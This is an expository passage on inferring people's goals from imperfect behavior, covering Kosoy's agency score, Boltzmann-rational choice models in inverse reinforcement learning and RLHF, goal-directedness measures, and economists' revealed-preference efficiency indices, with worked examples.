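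The critic is right that nobody has proved the conjecture, but the problem posed by the reversed explanation doesn't depend on it. Even if the real explanation is the shortest of all, it is only a few bits shorter than the reversed one, and that difference depends on the language in which the explanations are written, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to help someone or do the opposite.

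Listening to people doesn't by itself separate their goals from their errors either. What a person would say, such as "I should be exercising instead of watching TV", is part of their policy, so all four bad explanations account for it too. A planner that ignores its reward can produce both the laziness and the complaint about it. We can treat the complaint as evidence of a goal only if we assume that people's statements about their goals tend to be true.

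### Kosoy's reply

Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest explanation of the behavior, whereas Kosoy looks for a goal that is much shorter than any policy that serves it as well as the person's policy does. Penalizing computation can therefore help her method but not theirs. The penalty widens the gap in length between a goal and the policies that achieve it, but it doesn't make a degenerate explanation any longer than the policy.

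The commenter who had pointed out that a small wrapper turns a contrived reward function back into the policy also argued that any trick that shortens the reward function shortens the policy too, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward. The commenter asked how Kosoy's condition could ever hold.

Kosoy agreed that it never holds for that reward function, but it can hold for other goals, and her definition requires only one goal for which it holds. The wrapper doesn't undermine the definition, because the commenter's inequality applies to one way of choosing the reward and Kosoy's condition is about the best way.

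The other bad explanations of the clerk fail too. The all-zero reward has a g of 0 because all policies tie under it. A reward that subtracts a point for each thing he does makes his policy the worst possible, so g is again 0. If his goal is to give wrong answers, nearly every policy does at least as well as his, so g is about 0 and the log weight is about −20. The goal of giving right answers had a log weight of about 30 when the baseline took computation into account and the answers were hard to find. Kosoy's rule therefore favors the clerk's goal over its opposite by about 50 bits, whereas a simplicity prior gives them nearly equal weight.

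### What the competence assumption adds

None of this refutes the theorem. Kosoy's rule works because it considers only planners that achieve their goals well, and the clerk's behavior can't show that he has such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and conclude that any successful method needs some. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which means people must already share such assumptions. They also describe an earlier method, published by Ratliff and colleagues in 2006, that makes an assumption similar to Kosoy's. It looks for rewards under which the observed policy beats most others and falls only slightly short of the best.

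The assumption can be false. Suppose someone has wired the clerk's "yes" and "no" keys the wrong way round, and he doesn't know. He now records 90 wrong answers, and Kosoy's rule gives "wants wrong answers" almost exactly the weight it used to give "wants right answers". His full policy also includes what he would do if a colleague told him about the keys, which is to start recording the right answers. How much this helps depends on the probability the prior assigns to someone telling him.

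Kosoy's broader defense of treating people as agents is that we can't ask whether an AI system is safe or good for us without already thinking of ourselves as having more or less definite values. She compares this to the sun's center of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though it has no perfectly precise definition. Her argument is a good reason to assume that people have goals, but a weaker reason to assume that they pursue those goals well, which is the assumption we need to tell a goal from its opposite.

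The assumption also doesn't exclude a wrong goal that is short and that the person happens to serve well, like driving past the bakery.

### The uniqueness conjecture

One might hope that wrong goals drop out as a person becomes more competent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy tried to state this precisely for the easiest case. The prior is known, the agent's score is infinite, and its policy is exactly optimal for some computable utility function. She conjectured that if the policy is optimal for two computable utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, then they are locally equivalent. This means that around any history there are constants α > 0 and β such that

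*U*₁ = α*U*₂ + β

for all histories that begin the same way for long enough. The two functions would then differ only in their units and zero point, once the early part of the history is fixed.

A commenter asked whether one could slightly change the utility function far from anything the optimal policy does. In Go, scoring some weird losing position as −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was obviously false. One can pick any action the agent never takes and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero. Utilities in her setting are never negative, so this cannot make the action more attractive, and the same policy remains optimal even though the two utility functions differ on that branch.

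If a driver never takes the ferry, her behavior may fit both a utility function that values some island trips highly and one that values none of them. An assistant that can get her a cheaper ticket needs to know which is right.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which depend on how the future would respond to the agent's actions.
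- Claim only that the two functions agree on histories the policy can produce. Kosoy noted that this may not be enough for an assistant that is supposed to outperform the person.
- Require the policy to be optimal even in situations it would never get itself into. She didn't see how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

The first repair also has a counterexample. An agent has two actions and sees one of two signals at each step. It wants the first signal to repeat from the start for as long as possible without a break. If this opening run has length *k*, one utility function gives 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and the other gives 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. With a suitable prior, the action that usually produces the first signal is always best under both functions. Yet no fixed scale α and shift β convert one function into the other near the endless run, because matching them at length *n* requires α = (3/2)ⁿ, which grows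 with *n*.

The difference matters when the agent must decide whether to gamble. A 60% chance of an endless run, with no run otherwise, is worth 0.6 under both functions. A certain run of length one is worth 0.5 under the first and 0.67 under the second. An assistant should therefore recommend the gamble if the first function is the agent's goal and the certain run if the second is, but it can't infer which is right from the agent's past behavior. The example is limited because "always take the first action" is a very simple policy, and its score is far from infinite. The commenter who proposed the example suspected that the problem persists for agents with infinite scores, but found it hard to construct a concrete case.

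In a later update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports progress on several other problems, including regret bounds and rewards that depend on hidden parts of the world, but doesn't list a repaired version of the conjecture.

Others have made different assumptions about competence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer of someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero or that their policy converges to a noisy version of the optimal one. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

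Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict its choices without knowing its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both. They construct two models of the world that the system might have, both consistent with everything observed so far. Now suppose patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The treatments' expected scores are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so an observer who knows that the system maximizes the score still can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove conditions under which past behavior is enough to rule out a decision.

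Kosoy's conjecture avoids this by taking the prior as given. When both the prior and the utility function are unknown, she proposes recovering only their product. For example, someone who thinks a flood has a 1% chance of happening and would lower their utility by 100 points will pay as much to prevent it as someone who thinks it has a 2% chance and would lower their utility by 50.

### Looking inside the person

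Some AI safety researchers think it is a mistake to treat people as black boxes when inferring their goals. A behavioral definition of a goal uses only what a system does, while a cognitive definition uses how it decides. Under one cognitive definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches possible plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Supporters of the cognitive approach argue that the standard behavioral theories cannot describe a system that pursues a goal without taking the best actions, so finding such a system's goals requires studying its cognition.

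Kosoy's score is a behavioral definition that does allow for it. Still, inspecting an agent's internals could provide evidence that behavior can't. A planner that searches for high rewards and a planner that ignores its reward can produce the same answers, but only the first contains a search. But it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents, and interpreting the findings would also require a rule. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless one also had a function that takes in the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

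Christiano raises a similar concern about learning an error model with ordinary machine learning, which favors whichever model predicts best. The theorem shows why this fails. Every explanation of a policy makes the same predictions, so predictive accuracy can't choose between them. He grants that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks advances in cognitive science are more likely to reveal that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it. If so, studying the brain won't identify a unique goal either.

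Kosoy's later work distinguishes less sharply between behavior and cognition. In the physicalist version of her theory, an agent can run computations on an internal computer. The agent's requests to the computer count as actions and the results as observations, so its policy covers what it would think as well as what it would do. Kosoy remarks that the policy in a sense reflects the agent's conscious thoughts, and that this version of the score is far from purely behavioral. Finding such an agent in the world requires checking that the computations it supposedly runs are physically taking place.

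Observing people's thoughts could help with desires they hide, but the observer would still have to assume that those thoughts serve their goals fairly well. If a woman would like to quit her job but would never say or do anything to show it, her private planning might still contain evidence of the wish. But Mindermann and Armstrong's proof applies to any policy, including one that covers thoughts. A planner that ignores its reward can prescribe daydreams about quitting just as it prescribes going to work.

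## The Boltzmann model: errors as noise that grows rarer as they cost more

Most researchers who infer goals from imperfect behavior use the Boltzmann model rather than anything like Kosoy's score. It assumes that people choose partly at random, and that the worse an option is, the less often they take it. The probability of an option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) ÷ Σ_b exp(β*V*(*b*))

where *V*(*a*) is the value of everything the choice leads to, the sum runs over all available options, and β is the rationality constant. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best one. Between two options, only the difference in value matters, and the odds in favor of the better one are exp(β × difference). Suppose a driver takes the highway nine times for every time she takes a road that is 20 minutes slower. The model then implies that she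 takes a road that is 40 minutes slower once for every 81 highway trips.

### From Luce's axiom to language models

The formula comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that making desirability the exponential of reward turns Luce's rule into the Boltzmann model.

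Random utility theory reaches the same formula by assuming that a person always takes the option that looks best but misjudges each option's value by a random amount. If these errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses normally distributed errors, which give a very similar curve, and interprets the spread of the errors as a limit on how small a difference the person can discern.

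Two methods brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version (2007) uses it to calculate how likely the observed actions are under each reward function, and returns a probability for every candidate. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) started from the principle of maximum entropy, under which one assumes the most random behavior consistent with what one knows. A person who earns a given amount of reward and is otherwise as random as possible is a Boltzmann chooser. Their method returns only the reward function that fits best. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), practitioners prefer Ziebart's method because it handles large problems better.

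The two-option case, called the Bradley–Terry model, is now common in training language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward to their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways real comparisons violate the model. Some annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no assignment of rewards can make all three of those choices more likely than their opposites. When annotators want different things, developers can't recover the mix of preferences from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more answers.

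### Why the rationality constant can't be separated from the scale of utility

The constant β and the values enter the formula only as a product. If we double every value and halve β, all the probabilities stay the same, so a careful person with mild preferences behaves exactly like a careless person with strong ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to an observer who assumes the wrong amount of noise. If the true β is twice the assumed one, the observer infers a reward function twice as large as the true one.

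This is usually harmless for one person, since the best policy stays the same, but it matters if an assistant has to weigh one person's goals against another's.

A payment of known size can separate β from the strength of a preference. Suppose a worker picks the early shift over the late one 90% of the time, but picks each equally often when the late shift pays $10 more. This means the early shift is worth $10 more to the worker, and β is about 0.22 per dollar. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind. It first learns each person's costs multiplied by that person's β, then adds payments to estimate β. The resulting costs are in dollars, and a dollar may matter more to one person than to another.

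### The clerk under both models

The clerk who got 90 of 100 answers right faced equal stakes on every question. If a right answer is worth one point, the best-fitting constant is ln 9, or about 2.2 per point, because his odds of being right are nine to one. The model gives his exact list of answers a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 2^(−46.9), compared with 2^(−100) under random answering. The Boltzmann model therefore fits his answers better than the random model by 53.1 bits, which is close to his agency score of 55.9 bits with a uniform baseline. The two numbers stay close at other levels of skill.

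| Right answers out of 100 | Boltzmann lead over random, in bits | g, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 70 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 80 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| 90 | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| 95 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

They nearly agree because, at equal stakes, both depend only on how many errors the clerk made. There are about 2^44.0 lists with exactly ten errors, and the Boltzmann model gives each the same probability. If it put all of its probability on those lists, each would get 2^(−44.0). But someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 13% chance of making exactly ten errors, so the model spreads the other 87% over lists with different totals, which lowers each ten-error list's log-probability by 2.9 bits. The agency score also counts the lists with fewer than ten errors, but these are comparatively rare, so it loses only 0.2 bits. The gap grows slowly with the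 number of answers, and with 9,000 right out of 10,000 it would be about six bits out of more than 5,300.

The Boltzmann figure slightly overstates how well the model fits, because it uses a constant chosen after seeing the answers. If we instead treat every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the lead falls to about 49.4 bits.

The Boltzmann model assumes competence by requiring β to be zero or more. If β could be negative, "wants wrong answers" with β = −2.2 would fit the clerk exactly as well as "wants right answers" with β = 2.2. The first is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation. The requirement rules it out because the best fit for "wants wrong answers" is then β = 0, which fits no better than random answering.

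### Where they part

When stakes are unequal, the Boltzmann model uses the size of each loss to set the chance of an error. The constant that gives the clerk a one in ten chance of missing a one-point question gives him a one in 730 chance of missing a three-point question. A single slip on an important decision can therefore be strong evidence against the goal he really has.

The agency score depends only on how whole policies are ranked. Suppose the clerk earns $1 for each right answer up to 80 and $100 for each one after that. Ranking the lists by pay gives the same order as ranking them by right answers, so g is still 55.9 bits. The Boltzmann probabilities would change, because the sizes of the gaps between the lists have changed.

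The Boltzmann model also gives a probability to each choice. For example, it predicts that the clerk will get the next question right with probability 0.9, whereas the score doesn't predict any particular error. Researchers can fit the model to whatever decisions they have observed, while the score requires the whole policy. This makes the Boltzmann model more useful in practice and much easier to test.

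### Three tests

#### Similar options

In Luce's rule, every available option adds to the total, including near-copies of other options. If one path goes left around an obstacle and an equally good one goes right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the one already there, the probability of going left drops to 25%.

Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 80 participants, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path on a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. Their own model, LESS, which gives less weight to paths that resemble many others, predicted 47.5%. That did not differ significantly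 from the observed share, but this is weak support because the group had only 37 people.

The same flaw affects inference. A Boltzmann observer learns too little from a demonstrated path that has many close alternatives and too much from one that has few. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. The observer can't consider every motion of the arm, so it compares a demonstration with a sample of motions. When learning from one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model across samples of up to 100 motions. The Boltzmann model was more consistent when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations. Nobody knew the participants' exact preferences, so these tests can't show which model was more accurate.

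Kosoy's score has a similar problem if the baseline is uniform. If a town replaces one fast road with three nearly identical ones, a larger share of the possible policies are fast, so a driver's score falls even though she drives as before.

#### Repeated errors

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the commuter wants a short trip, the usual Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on day five. The model treats each day's error as independent, so earlier errors don't affect its predictions.

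Their alternative applies the formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β*J*(π))

*J*(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it after each action. After four days, policies that take route A have most of the probability, so the observer predicts route A for day five. The space of policies is too large to handle directly, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to approximate the distribution. Each random input to the network produces a different policy, and the training favors policies that earn high reward while keeping them varied.

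They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it used no human data beforehand and had less than three minutes of play to adapt. Artificial teammates trained with the policy version also did better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, teammates that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't.

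Laidlaw and Dragan's model is the closest in the Boltzmann family to Kosoy's rule, because both weigh whole policies. Her rule has a sharp cutoff at the person's level of performance, whereas the model's probabilities fall smoothly as policies get worse. However, Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in every test and left to future work the use of their model to infer rewards, which is harder than predicting actions.

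#### How much better an option is

Under the Boltzmann model, an observer can learn more about how much better the best option is from someone who errs 10% of the time than from someone who always chooses it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for people who are still learning. If the person's choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known constant, an observer can recover the relative values of all the options. An observer who assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero can at most learn which action is best.

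That information is reliable only if the formula is right. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected to the original, and 95% prefer another answer with a dangerous drug dose corrected. The model implies that the two corrections are equally valuable. But people may agree about a difference because it is easy to see, even if it hardly matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection to using choice frequencies to measure how much people care, and reports that the model poorly predicted the preference strengths people stated directly. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so choice frequencies often can't be measured.

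### How much damage a wrong model does

Everyone in this literature accepts that the Boltzmann model is false. They disagree about how badly this affects the inferred goals.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality to inference that always assumes Boltzmann choice. In random environments and a driving task, using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward, missing a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

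Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which mistakes in the model are safe. If we only need the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model works for any person who, in every situation, takes each action sometimes and the best one most often, even if their errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. If we need the reward to rank all policies correctly, we can safely get only β wrong. If we instead assume that people are fully optimal, no misspecification is safe, even when only the best policies need to match.

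A person can make scattered mistakes and still pass the weaker test, but someone who usually chooses the wrong option fails it. Changing β doesn't help, because for any positive β the model implies that whichever of two options a person chooses more often is the better one.

The guarantees also require the observer to know how the world works and how strongly the person discounts later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about either can produce an error of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

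For example, suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a cafe and takes away 1,000 points for leaving one step later. For someone who multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, the later loss is worth exactly 990 points on entry, so the gain and loss cancel and don't affect what they do. For someone who multiplies by 0.98, the loss is worth 980, and each visit gains 10 points. Scaling up both rewards can make this gain as large as we like, so the same reward function can be irrelevant to one person and dominate the other's behavior. An observer who is slightly wrong about the discount can't reliably tell whether the person cares about the cafe.

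They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behavior can reverse the conclusion. If one person goes left 50.1% of the time and another goes right 50.1% of the time, they behave almost identically, yet the model yields opposite goals for them. This is less worrying for someone like the clerk, whose behavior is far from random. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true one is still allowed.

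Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also prove a bad worst case. When actions are continuous, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the inferred reward can still be badly wrong. To show this, they construct a person whose behavior is distorted at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the real and assumed behavior. Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch to vanilla. The condition fails in a simple navigation problem that they describe.

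Hong and colleagues ran experiments on small grids and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how the spacecraft moved, or were still learning. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They started with a model of near-optimal play and gradually mixed in a model trained on the real players. As the model became more accurate, the error in the inferred location of the pad shrank, and small mistakes in the model never caused disastrous errors in the inference.

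Skalse and Abate object that the distance Hong and colleagues use is a poor measure of whether two goals agree. Doubling a reward function puts it far from the original without changing what the person wants, while two very small reward functions can be close together and rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish when log-concavity holds. The experiments don't resolve the dispute, because the observer had to infer only one number, such as the location of the pad, so few of the spurious goals in Skalse and Abate's proofs could arise. Better models of people probably help when the remaining uncertainty is this narrow, but it is much less clear that they help when someone's whole utility function is unknown.

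*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that when an expert is slightly mistaken about the task, the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations the observer collects.

### Letting the constant vary

One fix keeps the formula but sets β separately for each judgment. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice between two answers. If a bias seems likely, they set β near zero, so the choice has little effect on the inferred reward. Otherwise they set it near one.

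They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 biases, using simulated choices that favored the biased answer three times out of four. With any fixed constant they tried, the trained model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the varying constant, it was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Even when five out of six choices were biased, it was right 53.5% of the time.

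The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved on the fixed constant by more than 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, it improved by at most one point. The method therefore uses the judge as its error model, and someone still has to decide which choices count as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic, but argue that doing so is acceptable for biases that psychologists have studied for decades.

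Another approach estimates the goal and the error model together and reports the uncertainty in both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game in which they decide how much to contribute. The method calculates how likely each observed contribution is under many combinations of preferences and behavioral parameters, such as how much the player discounts the future, then averages over the behavioral parameters. If two explanations fit equally well, the estimate of the preferences stays uncertain. This avoids the false confidence that can come from fixing the error model in advance, but the true explanation still has to be among those considered.

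### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The Boltzmann model can also measure how strongly a system appears to pursue a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as how much a goal improves predictions of behavior over random guessing. For a given utility function, the method finds the most random policy at each achievable level of expected utility. In a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies with different values of β. MEG is the expected log probability that the best-predicting of these policies gives to the actual decisions, minus the same quantity for uniform guessing.

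In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so the best-fitting constant is ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the expected value is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, or one bit. The clerk's MEG for right answers is 53.1 bits, his lead over random answering.

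Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because β is fitted separately for each utility function. A system gets a MEG of zero for any goal it can't affect. But a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative. They note that one could give such a policy a negative score instead. Kosoy's score needs no such correction, because g is already near zero for a reversed goal.

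When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest value obtained by any utility function in a chosen class. If the class includes functions that reward the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the familiar problem of contrived goals. Kosoy penalizes complex goals, while MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the utility function can depend on. For example, they might allow it to reward the mouse's location but not its movements.

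This doesn't always identify the right goal. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal region, which the researchers enlarged from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the task became easier, the optimal policy's MEG for the true goal fell, because doing well became weaker evidence of trying. Its MEG with the goal unknown stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behavior better. Kosoy's score could lead to the same mistake unless the narrower goal takes enough extra bits to describe, because fewer policies reach that goal.

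Calculating MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so observations of past behavior aren't enough, and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. A system's MEG value also depends on which situations it encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different values if they differ in their first move and end up in different places.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective, because such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence a particular set of variables gives that a system is goal-directed, and warn that a system with a low value may be pursuing something nobody measured.

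## Shoppers scored by the share of their budget they waste

Economists have had a graded measure of competence since the early 1970s. Like Kosoy's score, it requires no model of how people err and no utility function chosen in advance. It is based on the smallest share of their money that people must be wasting if their purchases serve any stable goal.

The measure rests on revealed preference, the idea that people show what they prefer by what they buy. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, she likes A at least as much as B. If B costs strictly less, she likes A strictly more, because she could have bought B and had money left for something extra. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if her purchases show, directly or through a chain of such comparisons, that she likes A at least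 as much as B, then A wasn't cheaper than B when she bought B.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. Afriat called the condition cyclical consistency, and *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) traces the name GARP to a 1982 paper by Hal Varian. The utility function can be constructed from the purchases. For each purchase *t*, with prices *p_t* and bundle *x_t*, one looks for a utility level *U_t* and a positive number λ_t, the worth of an extra dollar at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases

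*U_s* ≤ *U_t* + λ_t *p_t* · (*x_s* − *x_t*)

Here *p_t* · *x* is the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p_t*. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can quickly find numbers that satisfy them or show that none exist. The utility of any other bundle *x* is the smallest value of *U_t* + λ_t *p_t* · (*x* − *x_t*) over all purchases *t*.

Every policy maximizes some utility function, but Afriat's theorem isn't trivial, because the utility here depends only on the goods in the bundle and must rise as the shopper gets more of them. It can't depend on the date of a purchase. However, the function has two fitted numbers for every purchase, so its description gets longer with each purchase recorded. Kosoy's complexity penalty would increase with that length, but Afriat's theorem includes no such penalty.

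### The critical cost efficiency index

A shopper spends $10 a week on rice and beans. In week 1 rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 3 kilos of rice and 3.5 of beans. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and she buys 3.5 kilos of rice and 3 of beans.

| Bundle | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg rice, 3.5 kg beans (bought in week 1) | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| 3.5 kg rice, 3 kg beans (bought in week 2) | $9.50 | $10.00 |

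Each week she paid $10 for one bundle when the bundle she bought in the other week cost $9.50. No utility function that rises with both goods can make both purchases her best choice. A trader could exploit her by buying each bundle in the week it costs $9.50 and selling it to her in the week she pays $10, earning $1 on $20 of sales. Economists call this a money pump, and some measure inconsistency by its size.

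Afriat's own measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, describes as arguably the most common. It discounts every budget by a factor *e*, so buying A reveals a preference over B only if B cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and conflicts disappear. The index is the highest *e* that leaves no conflict. With *e* at 0.96, the shopper's $10 budget counts as $9.60, so the $9.50 bundle is still strictly cheaper each week and the conflict remains. At 0.95, the budget counts as $9.50, so neither bundle is strictly cheaper, the conflict is gone, and her index is 0.95.

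*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of Afriat's theorem that shows what this number means. Purchases are consistent at level *e* exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes each of them at least as good as anything the shopper could have bought with a fraction *e* of her budget. For this shopper, one such function is the total number of kilos plus the number of kilos of whichever good she has less of. Both of her bundles have a utility of 6.5 + 3 = 9.5. She could have reached 10 with her $10, or 9.5 with only $9.50, so she wastes 5% of her budget. Every other increasing utility function implies at least that much waste in one of the two weeks.

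Like Kosoy's competence assumption, this index sets a lower bound on how well the shopper does. But the bound depends on her worst conflict, so the index can be low after one large blunder and high after dozens of small ones.

Varian refined the index by allowing a different discount for each purchase, which shows where the waste occurs. For the shopper, it is enough to discount one of the two budgets by slightly more than 5% and leave the other unchanged. The Houtman–Maks index counts the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other, which here is one of two. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that Afriat's and Varian's indices change smoothly with the data but aren't accurate, while the Houtman–Maks index is accurate but can jump. The inaccuracy arises when another bundle costs exactly as much as the one the shopper bought, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026)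 also warns. Suppose she buys 5 kilos each of rice and beans when both cost $1 a kilo, then 8 of rice and 2 of beans when rice has gone up to $2. The second bundle also cost $10 on the first day, and the first was $3 cheaper than the second on the second day, so the purchases conflict. But the tiniest discount on the first budget removes the conflict, so the index is still 1.

### Finding the goal behind inconsistent purchases

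An index of 0.95 means that some goal fits the purchases fairly well, but it doesn't identify that goal. In *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (2018), Halevy, Persitz and Zrill built on an idea of Varian's to compare goals. For a given utility function, they calculate how much of each budget the shopper could have saved while still getting a bundle with the same utility. They prove that the smallest loss any well-behaved utility function can achieve equals the inconsistency index. Any further loss under a particular function comes from choosing the wrong function.

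The shopper's two weeks can illustrate the split, if we measure the loss by the larger of the two weekly amounts.

| Utility function | Cheapest way to do as well | Total waste | Due to inconsistency | Due to the wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total kilos plus kilos of the scarcer good | $9.50 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Kilos of the scarcer good only | $9.00 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Total kilos | $6.50 | 35% | 5% | 30% |

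The part due to inconsistency is the same in every row, so researchers can rank the candidates by total waste without assuming anything about how her errors arise. This ranking is the nearest thing in economics to Kosoy's rule for weighing goals, but it measures how much money the shopper loses rather than how few policies do as well as hers. It also has no penalty for complexity, so researchers keep the goals simple by choosing a family of functions with only a few adjustable numbers.

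Halevy, Persitz and Zrill tested their method on 203 people who chose between risky portfolios. In the first part of the experiment, each person picked points on a series of budget lines. The computer immediately fitted two utility functions to these choices, one with the new method and one with least squares, which minimizes the distance between predicted and chosen bundles. In the second part, each person chose from pairs of portfolios that the two functions ranked differently. Halevy and colleagues report that their method predicted about 54% of these choices, where guessing would get 50%. Among people whose fitted functions implied some taste for risk, it predicted 62.5%. The overall advantage is small, and the second set of choices may contain mistakes too, so the experiment tests how well the method predicts choices more than how well it identifies what people want.

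### Random shoppers as a baseline

Whether 0.95 is a good score depends on how hard it was to avoid a conflict. If a shopper's income rises every year and prices hardly move, she can afford everything she bought before and more. Her budget lines never cross, so GARP holds whatever she buys.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, therefore compared real consumers with simulated ones who choose at random. In the most widely used version, the simulated consumer is equally likely to pick any point on each budget line. If nearly all random consumers violate GARP, then satisfying it is good evidence that a real consumer isn't choosing at random.

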